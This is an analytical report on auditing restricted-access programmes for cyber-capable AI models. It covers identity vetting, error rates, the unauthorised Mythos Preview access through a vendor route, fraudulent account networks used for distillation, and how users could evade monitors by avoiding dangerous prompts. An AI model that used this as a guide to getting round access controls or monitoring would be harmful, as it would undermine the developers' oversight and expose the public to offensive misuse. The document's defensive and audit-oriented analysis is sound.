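Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though Red Team reviews have been taking longer. It sets no target for Specialized Access. An auditor of that tier would need to know whether Anthropic or the US government made the final decision.

OpenAI says its support staff can't override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. This protects the programme against people who try to talk a support agent into approving them. It also means that eligible applicants whom OpenAI refuses by mistake learn little about why.

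In August 2026, OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts and told those users to apply again. In a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue, re-verification now says* (2026), one user reported having access for more than a month, losing it, failing the new check and being told by support that the result wouldn't be changed. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this report. If it is accurate, OpenAI either admitted an ineligible person or later refused an eligible one. An auditor could find out which by applying the eligibility rule to the evidence from both checks, if OpenAI kept it.

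Neither company gives a date for routine re-checks on its programme pages. Anthropic reserves the right to review or withdraw access at any time. OpenAI removes individual approval when an account's security settings lapse, and a user reported in *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* that OpenAI had removed access in July because of a lapsed paid plan. OpenAI can see both of those changes in its own systems, but not that a company has new owners or a researcher has left her job, which are more likely to make someone ineligible.

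Suppose one customer in the invented launch becomes ineligible on an unpredictable day during the 90-day stage. Without re-checks, it keeps access for another 45 days on average and sends about 125,000 requests in that time. Re-checking every customer every 30 days cuts these averages to 15 days and about 42,000 requests. The developer can shorten the delay further by also re-checking as soon as it learns of a customer's sale or a new sanctions listing.

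Old approvals can also carry over into new programmes. When Anthropic moved Glasswing members into Specialized Access, they didn't need reapproval for current models, so an auditor should find out when Anthropic last vetted these members and which rule it applied.

### The vetting file

With a good vetting file, an auditor can apply the rule that was in force on the day of the original decision and reach a decision without relying on the reviewer's memory. If the auditor's decision differs from the reviewer's, the difference is an exception to investigate.

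| Step | What the file needs |
|---|---|
| Person | Document type, issuer and expiry date; how the checker matched it to the applicant; result and date |
| Organisation | Dated register extract; proof that the applicant represents the organisation |
| Owners | A chart of every owner found, with percentages and the source for each |
| Sanctions | Names searched; lists used and their dates; match setting; reason for clearing each near match |
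| Work and purpose | Dated copies of the evidence; the use the applicant described |
| Attestation | Exact text signed; signatory's name and position; date |
| Decision | Version of the rule; outcome and reasons; name of the reviewer or version of the software; any earlier applications |
| Re-check | Date due; events that would bring it forward; result |

Anthropic encourages applicants to supply links, but a linked page, such as a firm's entry in a certification directory, may have changed by the time an auditor opens it. The reviewer should therefore save a copy of the page as it appeared on the day of the decision.

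Some of the evidence is outside the developer's systems. Persona holds the ID and selfie images it collects for Anthropic, which can view the records on Persona's platform but doesn't keep copies of the images. An auditor who wants to repeat the identity check therefore needs access to Persona's records too. A useful minimum is NIST's requirement that identity providers with several ways of reaching IAL2 record which one they used and make that information available to the service relying on the result.

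Anthropic's applicants can't edit an application after submitting it, but they can download it with the terms as a PDF. An auditor could also ask a few customers for their PDFs and compare them with Anthropic's versions.

The developer should also keep files on applicants it refused. These files allow comparisons between similar cases and can show that an approved customer had been refused three times under another name.

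### How often vetting fails

Suppose that vetting catches each ineligible applicant 95% of the time. The invented launch has 10 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is

> 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

To bring the chance of admitting at least one ineligible applicant down to 5%, the developer would have to catch each one about 99.5% of the time. The share of admitted customers who are eligible is a poor measure of screening, because 200 of the 210 applicants were eligible. A developer that admitted everyone could report that 95% of its customers met the rule.

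The 40% figure assumes that everyone applies once. Anthropic lets an applicant whom it has refused reapply after seven days, and OpenAI's verification process sometimes offers another attempt. If one ineligible applicant tries 14 times and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting in is

> 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51, or about 51%.

Slow decisions help. If each review takes two weeks and the applicant then waits seven days, only four decisions fit into the 90-day stage, which cuts the chance to about 19%.

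Real attempts aren't independent, however, although the formula assumes they are. A reviewer who refuses a company because of its owner will probably refuse it again the following week. In the extreme case, 5% of ineligible applicants pass on the first attempt and the other 95% never pass, so the chance of passing is still 5% after fourteen attempts.

Applicants also learn from refusals, which raises their chance of admission on later attempts. Someone whose photocopied reference was rejected can forge a better one, and someone refused as a business can apply as an individual. If the chance of success starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeds is about 82%. Detailed reasons for a refusal help honest and dishonest applicants alike, which is one argument for OpenAI's decision not to explain its checks.

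The 51% figure is therefore too high for someone who keeps resubmitting the same form, but it may be too low for a determined attacker who fixes one weakness at a time, whom the developer most needs to keep out. The developer can reduce this risk by linking attempts that share a document, device or payment card and having a person review repeat applicants.

Errors can also be linked across applicants. Suppose a software fault is present 5% of the time and admits all 10 ineligible applicants, and the vetting otherwise catches them all. The chance that at least one gets in is 5%, compared with about 40% if each had an independent 5% chance. The average number admitted is half an applicant in both cases, but the software fault lets in all 10 at once.

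A developer can't calculate from its own files what share of ineligible applicants it catches, because it can count the ones it refused but doesn't know about the ones it admitted. An auditor who reviews the approved applications again will find careless decisions, but a forgery that fooled the first reviewer may fool the auditor too. Covert applications, in which testers pose as ineligible customers, are a better way to measure the share caught.

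Vetting also excludes some eligible applicants. If the developer refuses 5% of the 200 eligible applicants, it turns away 10 legitimate organisations with about 1,000 users. It correctly refuses only nine or 10 ineligible applicants, so about half of its refusals are mistakes. In an earlier version of its programme page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". Neither company's programme pages give a rate for either kind of error.

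### Open applications or an invited group

A developer can accept applications from anyone and judge them by fixed criteria, or it can choose a small group itself. OpenAI argued for the first approach in April 2026, a week after Anthropic opened Project Glasswing to its chosen partners. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" and more automation over time. The company considered it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

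The best argument for open applications is that no developer knows who all the defenders are. A water utility or the volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software may need the model badly without knowing anyone at an AI company. Refusing them harms them, because attackers can get help elsewhere. In February, OpenAI expected that many capable models would soon be widely available, including some whose weights anyone can download. If that happens, shutting defenders out of the best model will weaken their defences and delay attackers only a little.

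The best argument for an invited group is that attackers can't apply to join it, so they can't keep trying until they're accepted. The developer also needs to do little identity checking when it invites well-known companies such as Apple. Attackers would have to get in through an approved customer, which is still possible, as the unauthorised access to Mythos Preview showed. A small group can also protect people outside it. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including organisations that weren't invited, such as water utilities.

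Invited partners can't fix software they have never seen, such as a control system that a utility wrote for itself. If attackers are only months away from similar AI capabilities, it makes sense to start with a few companies whose products are widely used. But the longer the restriction lasts, the harder it is to justify leaving out everyone else.

Open, automated admission is easier to audit than admission by invitation, as long as the developer keeps the inputs and every version of the software. The auditor can rerun thousands of decisions, including refusals, and investigate any that produce a different result. If a developer instead invites 50 organisations, the auditor can examine every customer by hand but has no refused applications to compare them with.

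Even if an open programme is easier to audit than an invitation-only one, the audit may find more ineligible customers. If 5,000 people apply and 250 of them are ineligible, vetting that catches 95% of the ineligible applicants will still admit 12 or 13. The auditor will then probably find that the developer's claim that only eligible people use the model is false. A developer that invites 50 well-known companies may have no ineligible customers.

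Both companies now mix the two approaches. Anthropic takes open applications for its lower tiers, and OpenAI requires separate approval for Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber. This division is reasonable. Daybreak Blue gives an attacker little extra help, by OpenAI's own test, so admitting a dozen ineligible users may be acceptable if it also lets in thousands of defenders. Even one ineligible user on Daybreak Red could do serious harm, which justifies a slower human review even though it delays legitimate work.

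## Tying access to the people who were approved

The servers that run a model identify the account behind each request by its credential, such as an API key or the token that a browser gets at login. They can't identify the person typing. After a developer approves a customer, it therefore has to turn the approval into permissions on accounts, and then make sure that only the approved people use those accounts.

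### From approval to permission

The developer creates a record for the customer's organisation and sets up accounts for its users. It then gives those accounts an entitlement, a machine-readable permission to use a particular model at a particular tier. When a request arrives, the server looks up the account's entitlement and runs the model only if the entitlement covers the request.

The server should check that the user is still approved on every request. Some systems check only at login, so access continues until the session expires. If sessions last 30 days and the developer withdraws someone's access on the second day, that person can keep using the model for another four weeks. At the average rate in the invented launch, this would allow nearly 800 requests. The developer also has to decide what happens when the lookup fails. Refusing every request would interrupt legitimate defensive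 work, but allowing every request would open the model to anyone with an account, so refusal is the better choice for a restricted model.

The check has to cover every route to the model too. People may reach it through a chat app, an API, a coding tool, several cloud platforms, the developer's internal systems or systems the developer provides to contractors. If engineers build a separate check for each route, they can add a new route and forget the check. It is safer to put the check on the servers that run the model, because a new route then gives nobody access until someone grants it.

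An auditor can look for forgotten routes by starting at those servers and tracing every system that can send them requests. Starting from the customer list would miss any route that customers don't use.

Even checking every request may reveal little about the person making it. If the developer gives an entitlement to a whole organisation, any employee with a login will pass. If it gives one to an API key, the server can identify only the program making the call. A customer could put one key behind an internal chatbot used by 1,000 employees, and a cap based on accounts would count them all as one user.

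### Four ways past the check

An entitlement check can work correctly while the wrong person uses the model. The table separates four ways this can happen because the evidence for each is in a different place.

| Failure | Example | Why the check passes | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible customer | A company hides its owner and wins approval | The organisation has a valid entitlement | The vetting file |
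| Ineligible person at an eligible customer | An administrator adds a marketing employee to the security team's group | The administrator had the power to add her | The customer's staff records |
| Stolen or shared account | An engineer lends a friend his login | The credential is genuine | Device and network records, and the engineer |
| Onward access | A security firm lets its clients question the model through its own product | The requests carry the firm's key | The firm's product logs and client contracts |

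One disputed case of an ineligible customer involves a South Korean provider whose alleged ties to China worried US officials. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that Wired identified the provider as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier, and that the White House ordered its Mythos access revoked. The provider had joined Project Glasswing only in early June. South Korea's three major telecom operators denied any link to the US export controls, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

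If the allegation was right, better logins would not have helped, because every SK Telecom engineer with an account would have passed the check. The remedy was to remove the whole organisation. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* reports that a source familiar with Anthropic's internal affairs told the Washington Post the revocation came immediately after the discovery. An auditor could test this by comparing the time of the decision with the time of the last request any server answered for the company. Removing an organisation has to cancel all its accounts, keys and open sessions on every access route, because a single missed API key could keep working for months.

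### The Mythos Preview incident

Two weeks after Project Glasswing opened on 7 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since launch day. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed source who feared reprisal.

The group reportedly got in through a computer system that Anthropic reserves for outside vendors, which Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* described as contractors who help it develop models. These vendors are not Glasswing customers, so an auditor could have checked every account at every Glasswing organisation in those two weeks, found no exceptions, and wrongly concluded that the release had reached only its intended users.

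Anthropic confirmed very little. Reuters (2026) carried its statement that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor environment. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the company had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. VKTR reported that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it knew exactly how the group got in, whether it had revoked the access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive capabilities. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) noted that the investigation was still open on 22 April. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings since.

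Bloomberg's source claimed that the group used Mythos regularly, though not for cybersecurity, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model that day, but weaker evidence that access began on 7 April. It can't show that the group avoided hacking. Having broken in, the group has an obvious reason to call its use harmless, so only a complete log of its requests could settle that point. The weight of Anthropic's "no indication" statement depends on how complete the vendor system's records were and whether Anthropic had read them.

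If the press reports are right, several kinds of control failed. The vendor route had no effective check that each person was entitled to use Mythos Preview in particular. A permission meant for a contractor also worked for people with no contract, so Anthropic had not tied it closely enough to its owner. Monitoring failed to stop the group for two weeks.

Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted in TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, thought monitoring should have had a good chance of catching the unauthorized users, because Anthropic can "log and track model use" and only a limited group was supposed to have the model. But they may have sent very few requests. In the invented launch, five people using the model at the average rate would send about 2,000 requests in two weeks, or one in every 4,000. If the users avoided offensive tasks to escape attention, as reported,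 a monitor that looks for dangerous prompts would have found nothing. Anthropic had a better chance of catching them by comparing the people on the vendor route with a list of those who were supposed to be there.

David Lindner, the security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. More users do make a leak more likely. If each of 20,000 users has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a launch, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. But the outsiders in April reportedly got in through a vendor, so admitting fewer customers would not have kept them out.

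Contractor routes can also carry a lot of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives a figure well above the 50 million requests in the invented launch. The headline describes a safeguards problem and isn't evidence that any of those contractors were ineligible, but an auditor who left contractors out of the scope could miss a large share of a model's use.

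### Hardware keys

OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak accounts to use hardware security keys, small devices that store a secret and never reveal it. At login, the website sends the device a random challenge, and the device signs it with a secret that works only for that website's address. A fake login page has a different address, so it can't collect a signature that the real site would accept.

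This stops most remote theft of logins. It also makes casual sharing harder, though an owner can still hand over the device or log in for the other person. It doesn't protect a session that is already open, so malicious software on the user's laptop may be able to copy the session token and use it elsewhere. And programs usually connect with an API key, which is a string that anyone can copy.

OpenAI's requirement covers individual accounts. Employees of an approved organisation often log in through their employer's system instead, and the developer then depends on the employer to require hardware keys. An auditor should ask for that system's settings as well as the employer's attestation.

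### Staff lists and leavers

A developer also needs to know when a customer's employee leaves. Many companies keep a central directory of staff accounts and can connect it to outside services, so that disabling someone there also disables their account with the developer. Other companies send an updated list or rely on an administrator to remove people by hand.

Suppose that 20% of the 20,000 users in the invented launch leave their jobs each year and that every customer updates its list once a week. Leavers depart at random times during the week, so on average each one's account stays live for half a week:

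> 20,000 × 0.20 ÷ 52 ≈ 77 leavers a week
>
> 77 × ½ ≈ 38 live accounts belonging to former employees

About 38 people who no longer work for an approved customer can therefore still use the model at any time. Daily updates would reduce that number to five or six, while monthly updates would raise it to about 167.

The 38 people out of 20,000 are different each week. Nearly 1,000 users leave during the 90-day stage, and each one's account still works for a few days afterward. Most will never try to use it, but if each has only a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, there is about a 63% chance that at least one former employee uses the model during the launch, which would make the developer's claim false.

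A few slow customers can account for most of the leavers' accounts that are still live. Suppose that 150 of the organisations update daily and 50 update monthly. On average, about 46 leavers' accounts would be live at any time, roughly 42 of them at the 50 slow customers. Moving those 50 to weekly updates would reduce the total far more than making the other 150 update hourly.

The calculation leaves out several cases. Someone who moves from the security team to sales stays in the staff directory but may no longer be an authorised user. Contractors may never have been in the directory. API keys can be a bigger problem, because some systems leave a key working after its creator's account has closed. If 2% of leavers in the hypothetical launch left such a key behind, about 20 would exist by the end of the 90 days, and updating the staff list would not remove them. Giving every key an expiry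 date and a named owner reduces this risk.

An auditor can measure how long accounts actually stay open after people leave by comparing departure dates in a customer's payroll with the dates the developer closed the accounts. The developer needs a contractual right to see those payroll dates. Contracts can also ban sharing and resale, require prompt notice of departures and apply the same terms to subcontractors.

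### Software agents

Much of the use of these models now comes from software agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task. An agent usually works under the credentials of the person who started it. It can run overnight or start other agents, and it may keep running after that person leaves the company. All of this appears in the developer's log as one user's activity.

That is reasonable if the person gave the agent its instructions and receives its results. But suppose an approved engineer connects an agent to a company chat channel with 500 members, and the agent does whatever the members ask. All 500 can now use the restricted model through the engineer's account, although perhaps only ten of them are authorised users. If the agent also answers emails from outside the company, people nobody has vetted can use the model too.

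Anyone who can instruct an agent and receive its answers should therefore count as a user under the rule. Each agent should have its own credential, with a named owner, limited permissions and an expiry date. Auditors can then use the log to distinguish the engineer's own requests from the agent's, and closing the engineer's account can also shut down the agent.

OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers who use its coding agent, Codex, to switch from full access to a mode that reviews certain actions before the agent takes them. It also recommends permission profiles that list what the agent can access. These settings help with security, since an agent with broad access to a laptop could find and use a colleague's API key, and its activity would then be logged under the wrong person's name. But the settings only control the agent's actions, so customers still have to control who gives it instructions.

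### Partners and their clients

OpenAI also lets approved security companies use its restricted models on behalf of other organisations. These partners include consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG and security vendors such as CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), partners may build the models into products, managed services and client work, but may not transfer access to the underlying model "directly" to clients.

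Whether the model has reached the client depends on the arrangement. If a partner's consultant uses Daybreak Red to test a client's servers and writes a report, the client has benefited from the model but hasn't used it. If the partner sells a product with a chat box that forwards whatever the client types and returns the model's replies, the client's analysts can do nearly everything an account holder can. They are in effect using the model without OpenAI accounts, even though the partner may have complied with the wording of the rule.

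Many products fall between the two. Suppose a partner's software scans a client's code every night and lists the flaws it finds. The client can't write its own prompts but can choose the code. If the client uploads someone else's program, it gets a list of ways to attack that program.

A good rule would count a client as a user if its staff can decide what to ask the model and receive the replies, with neither a person at the partner nor a narrow product design limiting what they can get. If everyone who received the model's output counted as a user, the claim that a release reached only eligible users would fail as soon as a partner published a security advisory based on the model's work. A working exploit is just as dangerous in a consultant's report as in a chat window, but the contract can deal with dangerous outputs separately, for example by requiring proof that the client owns any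 code it uploads.

The choice of definition can greatly change the results. Suppose ten of the 200 customers in the invented launch are partners, each with 50 clients, and 20 analysts at each client use a chat box. Those analysts add 10,000 people to the 20,000 users the developer knows about. OpenAI says safeguards for partners can include identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight, depending on the work. An auditor would have to find out which of these applied to each product, then ask the partner which people typed the requests.

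### Cloud platforms

When a customer uses a model through a cloud platform, its employees log in to the cloud company's system, which checks their permissions and passes their requests to the model. OpenAI has acknowledged that it may know less about the user when a request comes through a third-party platform. It might know which customer sent the request but not which employee.

Suppose 40% of the requests in the invented launch come through the cloud platform. The developer may then be unable to trace 20 million requests to a person. It can check that each came from an approved customer's cloud account, but large companies often share such accounts between departments or subsidiaries, and their administrators can give outside contractors access. If only a bank's security team is eligible, the developer can't tell whether that team sent the bank's requests.

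A developer could refuse to offer its most restricted tier through cloud platforms. But many customers use a cloud platform because their code and security records are already there, and moving that material to another service creates its own risks. It would be less disruptive for the platform to assign each employee a fixed ID and attach it to every request they make. The developer wouldn't learn employees' names, but it could count users and spot an account that suddenly had 300 of them. An auditor could then ask the customer to match a sample of the IDs to its staff list.

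Without such codes, the auditor needs evidence from the cloud company, including its list of approved accounts and when it added and removed each one. If the developer removes a customer at noon and the cloud company applies the change at midnight, the customer keeps access for 12 more hours, and the developer's entitlement records won't show this.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Some people create accounts in bulk to get access. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Those accounts used Anthropic's ordinary services, which are much easier to join than Glasswing. A network of that size would stand out immediately in a launch with 20,000 users.

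The average per account is more relevant to a restricted launch. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, while an ordinary user in the invented launch sends 2,500 requests in 90 days. A developer that looked only for unusually busy accounts could miss the whole network. To find it, the developer has to compare accounts, looking for shared payment details, the same devices or similar questions at the same times.

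Tiers that accept individuals are the most exposed to false identities, because each one is a separate application. In a tier limited to organisations, an attacker would do better to get one company approved and create fake users inside it. Their accounts would share an employer, a network and probably a payment method, but so would the accounts of real colleagues, so comparing accounts would not expose the fakes. The developer would have to ask the customer to prove that its users exist, for example by matching accounts to payroll records and holding short video calls with a random sample of users.

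## What to record and how long to keep it

An auditor usually arrives after a launch has ended, so they can test only what somebody recorded during it. Checking a request against the eligibility rule requires four records.

| Record | Fields |
|---|---|
| Admission decision | Customer's legal name and ID; outcome and reasons; reviewer; version of the rule; date and time; link to the vetting file |
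| Entitlement change | Account, key or group; model and tier; old and new settings; who made the change, and under which admission decision; time saved, time it took effect, expiry |
| Access event | Request ID; time; customer, project and credential; user or agent; exact model; tier applied; route; network address; whether the server answered or refused |
| Rule or software change | Version; full text or code; reason and approver; time it took effect, and on which routes |

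The last row includes control software, the programs that vet applicants and check entitlements. If a faulty update opens the model to every account for two hours, the rule and the entitlements don't change, so auditors can find the cause only in the software record. Access events have to include refusals, because auditors can't tell from a log of successful requests whether the check ever stopped anybody.

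### From one request back to the rule

Suppose an auditor picks one request from the invented launch, which runs under version 3 of the invented rule. The records should lead back like this:

1. Access event 7731: at 09:14:06 UTC on 14 April 2027, model M answered a request that came through the API with key 204. The key belongs to user 118 at customer 31, a water utility.
2. Entitlement change 560: on 2 April the utility's administrator gave key 204 permission to use model M, under admission decision 31. Nobody changed that permission before 14 April.
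3. Admission decision 31: on 30 March a named reviewer approved the utility under version 3 of the rule.
4. Vetting file 31: this holds the register extract, the ownership chart, the sanctions search and the administrator's identity check, so the auditor can judge the application again.
5. Rule change 3: version 3 took effect on 10 March and version 4 on 1 May. The annex in force on 14 April lists the utility.

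The auditor still needs the utility's payroll to confirm that user 118 worked there on 14 April. If the request had come on 2 May, the auditor would have had to test it against version 4, even though the reviewer had approved the utility under version 3.

OpenAI's programme already has most of these links. OpenAI confirms to each approved organisation which users and models its approval covers. Each API key belongs to one project, so a key in the log leads to that project's settings. An auditor would have to check that OpenAI keeps a history of past settings as well as the current ones.

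A missing field can make a question impossible to answer:

| Missing field | What nobody can determine afterwards |
|---|---|
| Rule version on the decision | Whether the reviewer made a mistake or correctly applied an older rule |
| Time a change took effect | Whether a request sent around that time had permission |
| User or agent | Which of the people sharing a key used the model |
| Tier applied | Whether the user got the restricted version or the public one |
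| Route | Whether a fault on one cloud platform affected the request |
| Software version | Whether an ineligible user got in through a bad decision or a bad program |

The time field needs care because OpenAI tells administrators to allow up to about 15 minutes for a change to an API project to apply. An average customer in the invented launch sends about 29 requests in that time. If the log records only when the administrator clicked "save", an auditor can't tell which of those requests had permission.

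The server has to record the tier it applied to each request too, because a copy of the request may not show it. A Daybreak customer can send two requests to the same model with the same key and choose reduced refusals for one and standard safeguards for the other. According to OpenAI, a request to GPT-6.1 Terra that leaves the setting blank gets standard safeguards, whereas earlier models defaulted to the customer's highest tier. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the tier is part of the model's name, so an auditor has to convert one platform's log to match the other's before counting anything.

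### Access records and content records

Access records show who used which model, when and by what route. Content records contain the prompts and outputs. The auditor traced request 7731 back to the rule without knowing what user 118 had asked, and an auditor can do the same for any rule based on a list, an owner or a nationality. Access records, together with the vetting files and the customer's staff records, are enough to audit eligibility rules based on identity.

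Access records are also small. At an assumed 1 kilobyte per event, the launch's 50 million requests take up 50 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If the average prompt and answer together come to 80 kilobytes, storing the content takes 4 terabytes, which is still affordable. Cost is therefore a poor reason to delete access records early.

Version 3 of the rule also limits the work to systems listed in the utility's application, but access records contain almost no information about which systems a user targets. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote that broader access would require more confidence in who is using a model, what systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Access records identify the user, but the target usually appears only in the content, for instance as a server address in a prompt. The contract that proves authorisation may not appear in either the access records or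 the content.

A developer can sometimes keep only a small piece of the content. For example, it could extract the addresses a customer asked the model to scan, compare them with the approved list, and store only the addresses and the result. This works for a rule that names specific systems, but not for one that allows a purpose such as "defensive research".

Content also occasionally helps identify who is using an account. If the questions from an engineer's account suddenly switch to another language and another company's software, someone else may be using the account. Access records might also suggest this if they show a new device or network, but they would not if a friend used the engineer's own laptop.

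Reading everything for the sake of such cases would be excessive. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that monitoring each query affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs does. Access records can also reveal sensitive information. For example, a burst of requests from a bank's incident team at 3 am suggests that the bank has been attacked.

### The conflict with zero data retention

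Many customers want the developer to keep none of their content. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers for *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and many, especially in regulated industries, found data retention hard to accept. Their material included privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. A company that lets another party hold its data may also have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts. Security teams have a further reason to object, because their prompts can describe flaws they haven't fixed yet, and a thief who broke into the developer's archive could read them.

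Developers answer that they can't detect misuse without seeing how their models are used. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI warned that access to permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as zero data retention, particularly through third-party platforms. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Each variation looks unremarkable alone, and the pattern is visible only if someone keeps the prompts long enough to compare them.

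Both arguments are about customer content. Under zero data retention, OpenAI excludes customer content from its abuse-monitoring logs. It defines "system data" separately as account data, metadata and usage data without customer content. A customer with zero data retention can therefore still leave a full set of access records. The developer should state in the contract that zero data retention does not cover the access log, so that nobody later claims it did.

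Anthropic has set the stricter default for its restricted models. Its *Covered Models* applies to Mythos 5.2, its predecessors and the Fable models. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for at least 30 days on every platform, then deletes them automatically unless they are under safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. A temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers is listed only for the Fable models. According to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, requests to a covered model fail if retention is off, unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception. An auditor can test that control directly and should ask for the list of exceptions.

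Thirty days is a short retention period for an audit. On the last day of the invented 90-day stage, the developer would have the content of about 17 million requests and would have deleted that of about 33 million. If the auditor started a month later, nearly all the remaining content would be gone. The rest would mostly be conversations that the safety systems had flagged, which are a poor sample of ordinary use. A developer with a purpose rule should either have the auditor draw a sample every month or keep the content longer. If the audit ended 60 days after the stage did, the developer would have to keep content from the first day for 150 days.

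Both companies are now trying to monitor content without holding it. For Daybreak projects with zero data retention, OpenAI generally requires Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns in content that stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to review them.

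This arrangement handles confidentiality well but makes an audit awkward, because the customer being audited holds the evidence and reads the alerts. To see what user 118 asked, an auditor would have to request it from the utility. The contract should therefore require customers to keep content until the audit is over and to show the auditor a sample by request ID, on the customer's premises if necessary.

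The loss could extend to access records. In Anthropic's announcement, Cognition, which makes coding agents, says it expects that "customer data and identities never leave our side". If Cognition withheld identities in a product built on a restricted model, the model's developer would know that Cognition had sent a request but not which user it was for. Before approving such an arrangement, a developer should require at least a fixed code for each user.

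### What the cloud platforms keep

Customers who reach a model through a cloud platform can usually get good logs, but they often have to switch them on. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* describes a log that can capture the full request, the response and metadata for calls made through Bedrock. This log is off by default and can go only to a destination in the customer's own account. CloudTrail, a separate AWS service, automatically keeps a 90-day history of administrative activity. An auditor should check whether that history includes calls to the model in question.

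On Google's platform, administrators can't turn off the log of configuration changes, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information*. This log covers part of the entitlement record. To record access events, administrators have to enable another log, as Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* explains. Both logs are in the customer's own Google Cloud resources.

Microsoft customers choose where their logs go and how long to keep them. Sumo Logic, which sells log-analysis software, says they must explicitly enable logging for each Microsoft Foundry resource they want to monitor. Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration* says the logs leave out inputs and outputs by default. That is close to ideal for an identity audit, provided the entries identify individual users.

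Because these logs can't be created after the event, a developer that wants them should make logging a condition of approval and check that it is enabled before opening access. The platforms can enforce such conditions. Bedrock, for example, already blocks Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for any account whose retention setting doesn't allow them.

AWS and Anthropic give different accounts of who holds the content that Anthropic requires the platforms to retain. AWS's *Data retention*, which covers the models released in June, states that AWS shares prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which may keep them for up to 30 days. Anthropic states that data retained through Bedrock "stays in AWS", and requires it to be kept for at least 30 days. Both companies could be right if Anthropic's systems read the data inside AWS, or one page may be out of date. An auditor should find out who holds the content before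 the launch, because a request for evidence sent to the wrong company could use up much of the 30 days.

### How long the law requires

No law in the table was written for access logs of restricted AI models, but each can cover some of the evidence.

| Source | What it covers | Period | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export regulations, Part 762 | Records of exports and other transactions under the regulations | Five years from the latest of several events, including the export, a known re-export and the end of the transaction | If giving access counts as such a transaction |
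| US Treasury sanctions rules | Records of transactions under those rules | Ten years | Since March 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Up-to-date technical documentation | The Code of Practice sets ten years from when the model goes on the EU market | Duties since August 2025; the Code binds only its signatories |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least six months | Not yet; covers uses such as hiring |
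| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Personal data, including names in logs and identity documents | No longer than the purpose requires | Whenever the law covers the person's data |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Face scans and similar data | Until the purpose is met, or three years after the last contact, if sooner | People in Illinois, broadly |

The export rule matters most for the access log. Lawyers still disagree about whether access is an export, so Anthropic would be unwise to delete its records of foreign users from June 2026 before the middle of 2031. For a continuing customer, the five years may start only when access ends. If the utility joined in March 2027 and left in March 2029, the developer should keep the records of its access until March 2034. Even then, the developer needs permission to destroy any records the government has asked for.

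The EU's Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed, is less useful to an auditor. It lists limiting API access to vetted users as one possible safety measure and calls for developers of the most capable models to keep a description of their safety measures for ten years. An auditor could read how a trusted access programme was supposed to work, but the Code doesn't require the developer to keep records of the access events that would show whether the programme worked that way.

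Data protection law favors keeping less, and a US record-keeping duty doesn't automatically override it. The GDPR allows a company to process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one under EU or member state law. A developer that keeps a German engineer's records to comply with US export law needs another ground, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs hers. It could probably make that case for a log entry showing that she used the model at 09:14, but it would struggle to do so for a selfie taken five years ago.

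So different parts of the vetting file need different retention periods. A reasonable developer would keep the four records for five years after the customer leaves, or longer where sanctions rules require it, and delete identity images as soon as an auditor has tested a sample of them.

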